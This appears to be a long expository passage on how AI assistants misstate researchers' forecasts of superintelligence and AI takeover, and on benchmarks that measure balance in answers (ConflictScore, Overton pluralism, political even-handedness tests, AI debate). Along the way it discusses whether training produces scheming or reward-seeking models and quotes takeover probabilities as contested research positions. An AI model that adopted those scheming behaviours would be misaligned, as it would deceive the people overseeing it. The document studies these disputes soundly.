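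Scenarios are even easier to mistake for forecasts. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, tells a detailed story about the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that specific hypotheses are valuable "even if a particular one is unlikely". Detail makes a story less probable. If a scenario had ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance of all ten would be about 11%. But treating *AI 2027* as pure fiction would be just as wrong, because its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing.

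### Missing odds and conditions

Sometimes an author's own subtitle overstates the claim in the text. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) subtitled their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After ...". In the text, they call a "superhuman AI researcher" likely in 2027, but only if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. They give a 35–65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

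Secondary sources can also omit the uncertainty in the evidence behind that forecast. Lifland and colleagues report an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, and add that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports the same finding as twice the rate of a year ago, on well-scoped tasks, and gives no range. An assistant that cites either page for METR's conclusion should open METR's report first.

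Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, said at a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would mean "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives the period as three years and keeps the condition that labs fail to take proactive steps. Wilkins (2026) begins *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* by suggesting that a coin toss may be "the best odds we get" of averting a takeover over the next year or so. This shortens the period from three years to about one and presents the odds Christiano gave for a reckless path as the best available.

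The headline has a similar problem, because its "could" would fit any probability from 1% to 99%. Christiano gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year people would be dead, enslaved or unable to live normally because of collateral damage, and the article quotes that figure.

About a week later, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he described the risk of a takeover over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". His earlier figure of 20% also covered collateral damage, so the two figures are for different events. An assistant comparing them might miss this and report that he had halved his estimate.

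It is harder to say how much his view had changed since September, when he estimated the risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He probably became more worried, given how urgently he spoke in November. But "more like 10% than 1%" is a choice between two rough sizes, and 4% is also closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms (a factor of 2.5 rather than 4). "Christiano raised his estimate from 4% to 10%" is therefore more exact than anything he said. He also warned in September that his numbers don't come from a model that produces "precise or stable estimates".

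### One person's view and an organisation's

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, correctly identifies Christiano and reports that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board. An assistant that shortened the headline to "OpenAI puts takeover risk at 10%" would attribute his personal estimate to the company.

In his September statement, Christiano mentions OpenAI's prediction that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. He distinguishes this from his "personal forecast", which runs from several months to several years. A careless summary could attribute the company's 18-month prediction to him.

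An essay published on an organisation's website isn't necessarily the organisation's view. Erdil's 2025 essay is on the website of Epoch AI, a research group, but he notes in it that many others there expect much faster progress. Epoch AI also released a discussion between Erdil and a colleague whose timelines for some milestones differed from his by factors of two or three. Erdil now works at Google DeepMind, but writing "Google DeepMind expects full automation in 2040" would likewise misattribute his view to his employer.

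### Two forecasts that changed

Views about when advanced AI will arrive go out of date quickly. In July 2025 Patel appeared on another show, and the Limitless Podcast's summary of the episode gives his forecast as a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2040. On November 13, 2026, he gave a much earlier date. He said that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, "plausibly as early as next year". The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was an important reason.

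An assistant that found only the 2025 page would accurately cite a forecast that Patel no longer holds. He changed his forecast in the new essay but kept much of his criticism of current models. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published eleven days after that essay, he recalled arguing for a year and a half that models' weak learning abilities limit their usefulness. He still called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

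Erdil's view is more difficult to summarise because he has forecast several different milestones.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs | Median of 40 years, or about 2063 |
| April 2025 | AI does all remote work | Median of about 20 years, or 2045 |
| April 2025 | Algorithms improve ten times faster for at least a few months, while computing power no more than doubles | About 10% within ten years |
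| November 2026 | Software-only singularity | 10–20% within three years |
| November 2026 | "Full automation" | Median of 2040 |

The first row is from *AI Timelines*, a dialogue with Kokotajlo and the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The last two are from the November debate. In his written introduction to it, Patel says Erdil sees around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. In the transcript, Erdil calls this "10-20% likely to happen over the next three years", which runs to late 2029. Patel gave only the top of Erdil's range and moved the deadline almost a year earlier.

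The 20% and the 2040 date answer different questions:

P(intelligence explosion by late 2029) = 0.1 to 0.2

P(full automation by 2040) = 0.5

The first forecast gives a 10 to 20% probability of an intelligence explosion by a set date, late 2029. The second gives 2040 as the date by which Erdil thinks full automation will have reached a 50% probability. In his 2025 essay, Erdil expected automation to come mainly through a slower process in which a growing economy supplies more chips and data. If an explosion by late 2029 would always lead to full automation by 2040, it would account for 10 to 20 of the 50 percentage points, and slower routes or a later explosion would account for the other 30 to 40. The two forecasts are therefore compatible. An assistant that writes "Erdil expects an intelligence explosion in 2040" has wrongly merged them, and one that writes "Erdil has moved his forecast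 from 2040 to 2029" has reported a revision that he didn't make.

An assistant that relied on the 2025 essay would report Erdil's median date as 2045 and his probability of a software-driven acceleration over a decade as 10%. At a constant rate, 10% over ten years is about 3% over three, so his newer figure is roughly three to six times as high, although the two definitions aren't identical. The change in his median is less clear because Patel's introduction doesn't define "full automation". If the term includes physical work, the 2040 date is for a harder milestone than the 2045 date was, and the shift would be bigger than five years.

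An assistant that relied on old pages would also exaggerate the dispute. In the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo's median for the milestone was 4 years and Erdil's was 40. In November 2026, Kokotajlo thought an intelligence explosion before 2029 was more than 50% likely, and Patel reported that the two agreed on much more than he had expected.

### Altered and misplaced quotations

Assistants can also invent a quotation or change a real one. The EBU and BBC study of news answers examined the accuracy of direct quotations separately from sourcing. In an opinion piece quoted in Creatives Unite's *AI Assistants Threaten News Integrity and Public Trust, Major Study Finds*, the EBU's news director and the head of the publishers' association WAN-IFRA list "fabricated or misattributed quotes" among the failures that the assistants "consistently" produced. Both organisations represent news publishers. The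 word "consistently" doesn't give a rate for quotation errors, and neither do the study's overall error rates, which cover many kinds of problem.

Software can catch invented and altered quotations by searching the source for the exact words. But it will miss a quotation credited to the wrong speaker, as with Patel's words about Kokotajlo, unless it also records who said the words. In an interview transcript, the speaker's name may appear only once, above several paragraphs, so if the software splits the transcript after the name, the later passage no longer shows who is talking. Attaching an author to every passage, as AlignmentSearch did, wouldn't help when one page has three speakers.

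Paraphrases need a different check, because a fair paraphrase may share few words with the original. Peters and Chin-Yee found that models often broadened scientific findings when summarising them. Models may well drop the conditions from people's forecasts too, but the study did not test opinions. To measure how often an assistant misstates named people's views, a tester would need a dated list of what those people said.

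### A record for each position

Such a list could also help the assistant write the answer. Each entry would give the holder, the date, the exact claim, its strength, whether the source is first-hand, and any revision. The claim should include its conditions. This is how several of the forecasts above would look:

| Holder and date | Exact claim | Strength | Source | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
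| Patel, 13 November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030 | Expects it; no probability given | First-hand essay | Replaces "at least the better part of a decade" |
| Erdil, 27 November 2026 | Software-only singularity within three years | 10–20% | First-hand transcript | About 10% over ten years for a similar event in April 2025 |
| Erdil, 27 November 2026 | "Full automation", undefined | Median of 2040 | Second-hand, from Patel's introduction | Median of about 2045 for remote work in April 2025 |
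| Christiano, 9 September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control within a year | 4% | First-hand statement | "More like" 10% than 1% for a takeover, 16 November |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Likely | First-hand post | Kokotajlo gave 50% before 2029 in August |

Erdil has two rows because he made two claims. Patel's row has no percentage because he didn't give one, and an assistant shouldn't turn "expects" into "80% likely". The third row is marked "second-hand" so that the assistant will look for a place where Erdil defines full automation himself.

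The revision column takes the most work, because a page rarely links to the later one that replaces it. The assistant would have to search for the holder's name and the subject again, sort the results by date, and check that the milestone is the same. The AI Futures Project makes this easier than most. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an "automated coder" as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. It reports that Kokotajlo's median for this had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and explains why. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported in August that the team's timelines had shortened only slightly, but twelve weeks later the METR estimate changed them substantially.

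Records like these need regular updating, and an out-of-date one could be worse than none if the assistant relies on it and stops searching. Showing the date in the answer is a simple safeguard, because "In November 2026, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance" will still be true if Erdil later changes his mind.

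## Measuring balance without rewarding false balance

An assistant that credits every position to the right person still has to decide how much of its answer to give each one. To score that decision, a tester needs a standard for balance. There are at least four possible standards, and the same answer can score very differently depending on which is used.

### Four standards of balance

The simplest standard is equal space for each side. A tester can apply it without deciding who is right or how many people agree, and it suits disputes like the one over the counting argument, where both sides have made a serious case. It doesn't suit the question of whether reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking, because Højmark and colleagues' o3 experiments were far more extensive than vigji's failed replication. The replication belongs in the answer, but giving it equal space would make the evidence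 look evenly split.

Newspapers have created false balance on a large scale. *Balance as Bias* (Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, 2004) examined a sample of global warming articles published in four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, although climate scientists largely agreed by then that people were contributing to the warming.

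False balance may mislead readers even when they are told how many experts take each side. The psychologist Derek Koehler tested this in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). All the participants saw how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from issues without one.

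Wikipedia instead uses a rule of **due weight**. Articles should represent significant viewpoints in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources, and can leave out the views of a tiny minority. The article on the Earth, for example, doesn't discuss modern belief in a flat Earth. Editors can apply the rule to climate change because researchers have counted how many papers support each view. In 2013, John Cook and colleagues found that about 97% of paper abstracts that took a position on the cause of global warming attributed it to people.

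Nobody has a comparable figure for most alignment questions. There are few surveys, and prominence in the literature is a bad substitute because a few prolific writers produce so much of it. Wikipedia also discourages citing self-published sources such as blogs and forum posts, where alignment researchers conduct many of their arguments.

More surveys would help, but people also disagree about who counts as an expert. Suppose a survey reached 50 alignment specialists, 60% of whom expected training to produce schemers, and 450 other machine-learning researchers, 10% of whom did. The combined share would be

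0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%

An answer "in proportion to expert opinion" could therefore give this view 60%, 15% or 10% of its space, depending largely on which group of experts is chosen. The specialists know the arguments best, but they may also be a self-selected group.

A correct total can also hide mistakes about who believes what. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives an example in which 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group prefer some option. A model that swaps the two percentages still gets the overall 50% right. An assistant could likewise report correctly that half of researchers expect something but attribute the view to the wrong half.

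An assistant that covers every reasonable position doesn't need to count experts. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition that counts a position as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence favours it, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. By that standard, Belrose and Pope's objection to the counting argument should be included however few researchers share it. This approach works less well for questions with many answers. Erdil's 2025 essay alone mentions timelines to powerful AI ranging from two years to centuries, and a reader couldn't tell from a bare list which ones researchers take seriously.

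Someone also has to decide which positions are reasonable enough to include. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, compare this to the problem Wikipedia's editors face when they exclude fringe views. One solution they discuss is to sort *n* people into *k* positions so that any like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people is guaranteed representation. With 200 researchers and four positions, a group would need at least 50 members to have that guarantee. Ten researchers with a new argument would not have it, however good their argument was.

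Weighting positions by the strength of their evidence would help those ten, and it is closest to what most users want to know. It works fairly well for reward-seeking, where a reader can compare the experiments. But the dispute over Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that advanced AI will kill everyone is partly about what counts as evidence, so either choice of standard favours one side. If only experiments count, the prediction gets almost no weight, and if reasoning counts too, somebody has to grade it.

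A sensible tester would judge different parts of a debate by different standards. They would check whether the assistant weighs experimental results by the strength of the evidence, represents views in proportion to their support where a good survey exists, and covers the arguments that nobody can yet test. Most existing tests apply one standard to the whole debate.

### ConflictScore

*ConflictScore*, published in June 2026 by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Microsoft, compares an answer with the disagreement among its own sources. The procedure has three steps:

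1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. The model checks each claim against every source separately, and labels the source as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant.
3. Software combines the labels into two scores.

Let *n* be the number of claims, and let *s*ᵢ and *c*ᵢ be the numbers of sources that support and contradict claim *i*. Then

CS-C = (number of claims with both *s*ᵢ > 0 and *c*ᵢ > 0) / *n*

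CS-R = (1/*n*) Σ *c*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ)

Lower scores are better on both CS-C and CS-R. If nine sources support a claim and one contradicts it, the claim counts fully in CS-C, just as it would if the sources split five to five. It adds only 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1 to the sum for CS-R, compared with 0.5 for the even split. CS-R uses proportions of documents, not of researchers, and a conspiracy website counts as much as an authoritative reference, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

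The measure is meant to flag answers that score well on older measures. In one example, every claim in an answer had at least one supporting source, so the answer would get a perfect 1.0 on a standard factuality score. Four of the six claims also had an opposing source, which gave the answer a CS-C of 0.67 and a CS-R of 0.38.

A source counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it, so that the measure rewards qualified statements. For example, when someone asked Perplexity whether we should all get vaccinated, it replied that vaccination was strongly recommended for everyone. Two of its sources supported this and two contradicted it. All four would support an answer that recommended vaccination in general but mentioned exceptions such as severe allergies.

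#### How well it detects conflicts

The researchers tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on the labelling step, using 2,293 examples. When the model reported a conflict, it was right 98% of the time (precision), and it found 90% of the conflicts (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.94. These figures validate the labels but not the two scores computed from them.

They are also less reassuring for disputed subjects than they look. Only 434 of the examples came from contentious questions. In the others, the conflicts came from altered passages or from documents about different things with the same name. Of the contentious examples, 79 contained no conflict, but Gemini wrongly reported one in 13 of these and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 23. An assistant that relied on such labels would sometimes present a settled point as disputed.

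ConflictScore gives each source only one label per claim, which causes problems when a source reports both sides. Of 50 errors the researchers examined, 11 involved such a source, though 28 came from mistakes in the benchmark's labels. For example, if the loss-of-control chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* were an assistant's only source, ConflictScore could not detect a conflict, because that takes at least two sources.

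#### Prompts that ask for balance

The researchers then had three models write short reports on 100 contentious subjects, using sources that disagreed. The plain prompt did not mention disagreement. The balanced prompt included instructions to hedge and acknowledge conflicts. The strongest prompt had detailed rules, such as attributing information and making definitive claims only when the sources agreed. Each cell shows CS-C, then CS-R.

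| Model | Plain prompt | Balanced prompt | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.513 / 0.146 | 0.504 / 0.142 | 0.502 / 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.527 / 0.152 | 0.510 / 0.145 | 0.512 / 0.146 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 / 0.171 | 0.520 / 0.164 | 0.558 / 0.185 |

The prompts barely changed GPT-5.4-Mini's scores, and the strongest one made Qwen3-32B's scores worse than giving no instruction. The models may have ignored the instructions, or, as the researchers suggest, the detailed rules may have led them to write sentences such as "A reports X; B reports Y". Software that splits such a sentence into two claims will find that each conflicts with the other side's source.

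An example shows how serious this problem could be. Suppose an assistant has two sources, Carlsmith's report and Belrose and Pope's reply.

| Answer | How the software splits it | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting arguments give a reason to expect schemers. | One claim | 1 | 0.5 |
| Carlsmith thinks counting arguments give a reason to expect schemers; Belrose and Pope think they give none. | Two claims, without the names | 1 | 0.5 |
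| The same answer | Two claims, with the names | 0 | 0 |
| Researchers disagree about counting arguments. | One claim | 0 | 0 |

If the software drops the names, a good description of a dispute gets the same score as a careless one-sided claim. If it keeps them, the good description gets a perfect score, but so does the vague last answer, which explains neither position. An assistant could also score zero by avoiding the subject. ConflictScore therefore can't reliably distinguish a good account of a dispute from a careless one, and any test that uses it should keep each claim's attribution and measure coverage separately.

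The labels may be more useful for revising an answer than for grading it. The researchers tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to expose common falsehoods, by telling models which of their claims conflicted with a source and letting them answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when the prompt only encouraged it to pay attention to the evidence. These questions have right answers, though, and the number of sources that disagreed sometimes misled the models. One model correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, then changed its answer because several sources said that chewing it was illegal.

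### Asking people whether an answer includes their view

The Overton window is the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable in public debate. An answer has **Overton pluralism** if it includes all the reasonable positions in that range. Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured this by asking people who hold those positions.

The study recruited 1,208 people in the US and used 60 questions on politics, religion, family and other subjects. Each participant answered three questions, rated how well eight models' answers represented their own view, and voted on other participants' statements. Software grouped people who voted alike into viewpoints. A model counted as covering a viewpoint if the people in that group rated its answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

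A question about gun control produced six viewpoints. An answer that covered only the most popular one (61% of participants) and a mixed position (about 5%) would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. A weighted version of the score adds the shares of participants whose viewpoints are covered, which gives 0.66.

On average, models covered between 35% and 41% of the viewpoints, and all eight models' answers combined covered only 69%. On the weighted score, covering just the largest viewpoint on every question would have scored 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that. An answer that leaves out every minority view can therefore score higher than a broader one, which makes the weighted score a poor safeguard against false consensus. The unweighted score has the opposite weakness, because an assistant can raise it by adding views without saying how common they are.

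Coverage also differs from perceived neutrality. Across seven models, those with higher coverage tended to seem more politically slanted in an earlier study (a correlation of −0.41). With so few models, this could easily be chance, but it is plausible because a bland centrist answer might avoid offending people while representing very few people's views.

#### Replacing the people with a model

Surveys like this are slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried using Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict people's ratings on the political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results. But they calculated that figure by replacing one model's ratings at a time and keeping the human ratings for the other seven, which kept much of the ranking fixed. If we rank all eight models by the paper's predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26, and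 Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first.

A developer who used this judge to choose a model could easily choose badly. The judge's predictions of each person's ratings were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.70 for using that person's average rating of the other seven answers as the prediction.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* measures coverage against what crowds write, by splitting people's free-form responses into separate claims and checking how many a model includes. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief, which fits the earlier evidence that leading questions produce one-sided answers. Training may help more than prompting. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained to cover several viewpoints consistently did better than one that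 was only prompted to.

For an alignment question, the raters would have to be researchers, and there may not be enough. About 60 people answered each of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' questions, so a viewpoint with 5% support could depend on three people's ratings. Finding 60 informed people for a question about the counting argument would be hard, and the three with an unusual view might be the ones who wrote the papers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, which surveyed work up to October 2026, found only four eligible studies of Overton pluralism. All four used a general population as the reference, and none measured coverage of the views within a particular subgroup.

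### Developers' tests of political even-handedness

AI companies mostly test whether their models treat political opponents alike. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes a similar request from opposing perspectives, such as an essay in favour of one party's healthcare policy and an essay in favour of the other's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses on three measures:

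- **Even-handedness:** whether the two responses have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether a response acknowledges the other side through caveats or counterarguments.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines the request.

Even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. With so many models near the top, the test no longer separates them well.

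A model can score well for even-handedness without reporting disputes. Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, but only 35% of its responses acknowledged an opposing view. A model can score well by arguing skilfully for whichever side the user asks about. That is reasonable when the user has requested a persuasive essay, but a retrieval assistant built on a high-scoring model could still give a one-sided answer to a leading question.

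The two model graders, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar test. This agreement doesn't mean the grades were accurate. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A model judge scores each response from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason. One-sided coverage counts as bias only if the user hasn't asked for one side.

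The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Uneven coverage was among the three most common problems, and charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but that figure is low partly because most conversations aren't about politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones.

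OpenAI left web search out of the test because it involves separate systems for finding and selecting sources. The results therefore don't cover retrieval, where an assistant may lose one side of a dispute before the model starts writing.

#### Separating fairness from helpfulness

A model could treat both sides equally by being evasive with everyone. To address this, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, gave models the same request about paired subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and scored the responses in two ways. One score measures whether the two responses use similar rhetoric and framing, and the other measures whether they are helpful. A model that hedges everything does well on the first score but badly on the second.

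Frontier models scored between 25% and 47% for consistent framing, far below the 94–97% that the leading models got for even-handedness in Anthropic's test. The two tests used different models and prompts, and their judges also differed in strictness. Phan and colleagues' judge checked for 38 manipulation techniques, such as holding one side to a higher standard of proof. Anthropic had warned that models are less likely to pass when a test grades more dimensions. A figure such as "95% even-handed" is therefore hard to interpret without the grading instructions.

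Phan and colleagues call their second score "Helpfulness Consistency", but it is an average over all responses. A model that helped one side fully and the other only partly would get the same score as one that divided its full and partial help equally between the two sides. The difference would have to show up in the first score.

They also trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, to do well on both. Its framing score rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%, higher than any frontier model they tested. This is further evidence that training can achieve what prompts for balance often don't.

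#### Answers that both sides approve of

Stray and colleagues define neutrality by how people react to a response. They first keep only the responses for which no alternative would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Of these, the most neutral is the one with the smallest gap |*s*₁ − *s*₂| between the two sides' average approval, *s*₁ and *s*₂.

They tested this with 7,434 people in the US and 20 political issues. The table shows average approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, for four kinds of GPT-5.4 response.

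| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The response that gave each side a paragraph received only slightly less approval than one that simply agreed with the reader. On 60% of the issues, it was the most neutral of the eight responses tested. This is good evidence for giving each side equal space on political questions.

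Stray and colleagues deliberately chose disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, over factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They expect their standard to favour accurate answers on factual questions, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side, but they haven't tested this. If 95% of experts held one view and 5% the other, requiring equal approval would still give both groups equal weight. That could reproduce the false balance of the climate articles, although the definition can be adjusted for group size.

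### When the two sides are research positions

Some alignment questions are close to political ones. For "Should governments pause advanced AI development?", a tester could use paired prompts almost unchanged and ask supporters and opponents of a pause whether the answer describes them fairly.

Research questions need more adjustment because the two sides may not have equally good evidence. For example, an assistant might be asked to "Summarise the experiments showing that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking" or to "Summarise the experiments showing that it does not". An accurate answer to the first request can describe the o3 results in detail, but an accurate answer to the second has much less to report and should include more caveats. Anthropic's measure rewards similar depth and strength of evidence, so it could penalise an assistant for answering accurately. Training a model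 to improve its score might also teach it to overstate the weaker case.

Whichever side the user asks about, the assistant should be equally willing to help, describe each position in terms its holders would accept, and check favourable and unfavourable studies with the same care. The length of the answer and the confidence of its conclusion can vary with the side.

The pairs are also harder to write than those in political tests, which can usually set one party or policy against another. A researcher can believe that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking and doubt that it produces schemers, so a pair that set "AI is dangerous" against "AI is safe" would force that researcher to pick a side. Each pair should instead cover one question from a position map and reverse only the answer.

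*Clash of Languages* (2026), which applies Anthropic's grading instructions to prompts in different languages, includes a measure that testers could adapt:

gap = hedging when arguing against − hedging when arguing in favour

A positive gap means the model hedges more when it argues against a proposition than when it argues for it. In a political test, the ideal gap is usually zero. For a research question, specialists from both sides could write answers to the two prompts, and the tester could use the gap in hedging between those answers as the target. If specialists hedge more when they argue that reinforcement learning does not increase reward-seeking, a faithful assistant should too.

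## How an assistant should write about a live disagreement

A retrieval assistant can write about a live disagreement, such as the one over scheming, in three ways. It can give a **neutral summary** of the positions, a **summary followed by its own judgement** of which seems stronger, or a **direct answer with its uncertainty stated**, such as "probably not, but there's a 25% chance". Even two specialists who agree on how strong the evidence is could choose differently among these.

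The CONFLICTS benchmark calls for a neutral summary whenever opinions conflict, and OpenAI's written rules for its models make something close to that the default. Anthropic's rules leave a model more room to give its own judgement on questions of fact. Erdil and Christiano often give direct answers with odds, but they speak for themselves, and readers can look up what else they have said.

### What developers tell their models to do

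The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI reorganised it around five values in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, but still wants models to approach questions objectively by default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one because it thinks they would like to hear it.

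On a natural reading of this rule, an assistant should mention the dispute when answering a leading question such as "Why will advanced AI scheme against its developers?" The question shows what the user seems to believe, but it doesn't explicitly request one side, as "Write the case that advanced AI will scheme" does.

The previous version, from OpenAI (2025), gave more detail. On factual questions, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On most moral questions, it should give context without taking a stance. Where there are several perspectives, it should present the strongest arguments for each and divide its attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Where no valid opposing view exists, it should answer plainly, without "false neutrality". The document also lists selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints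 as ways a model could steer a user. Under the same document, a model lies if it deliberately withholds information that would materially change a user's understanding.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two versions "philosophically and practically similar". Neither version settles how to write about scheming. Questions about scheming are factual, but the science doesn't strongly support any answer, and nobody has counted how many researchers accept each one. An assistant told to divide its attention among the answers by acceptance and evidence would have to guess how widely each is accepted and argue about how well the evidence supports it.

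Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* is the company's final authority on how Claude should behave. The version published in January 2026 compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people on all sides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if the answer is unwelcome. According to the constitution, truth-seeking can also require disagreeing with experts.

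Those passages give conflicting guidance on an alignment question. The evidence on scheming is ambiguous, which favours reticence. But the question isn't a clash of values, and a researcher who asks for an assessment of the counting argument probably wants one. The character traits that Anthropic has trained into Claude since early 2024 are narrower. One of them, which concerns politics, is to avoid "strong partisan stances" on complex issues where reasonable people can disagree.

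Both companies admit that their models don't always follow these documents, so the rules are evidence of what developers want, not of what an assistant will do. OpenAI already had a Model Spec in August 2025, when GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to more than half of the DeepTRACE audit's debate questions.

People may not ask for verdicts very often. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations were about elections or voting. People asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US conversations, roughly one in 50 of those about elections. More often, they asked for information such as where a candidate stood on an issue. This pattern may not hold for alignment questions, because a vote is a personal choice, whereas someone who asks whether training will produce schemers wants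 a prediction.

### Do readers judge better when they see both sides?

The best evidence comes from research on AI debate, a proposed way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a person decides which is right. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend when an opponent is looking for its flaws.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this with 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged whether a claim was true, then either watched two copies of GPT-4o debate it or talked to a single GPT-4o adviser, and then judged again. The adviser argued for an assigned side, which was right about half the time. Both conditions lasted three rounds, and in both the AI systems could cite sources and the participant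 could ask questions. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 adviser sessions.

| Participants | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | One adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | One adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped people with mainstream views and sceptics by about seven percentage points each. Its advantage over a single adviser was large for people with mainstream views. For sceptics it was 4.7 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.2), although a caption elsewhere in the paper reports it as significant. People's confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate.

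This supports including the opposing case, but it isn't a test of neutral summaries. The participants could question both debaters, which readers of a written summary can't do. The claims also had answers that experts had checked against journal articles, and the dispute over scheming has no such answer.

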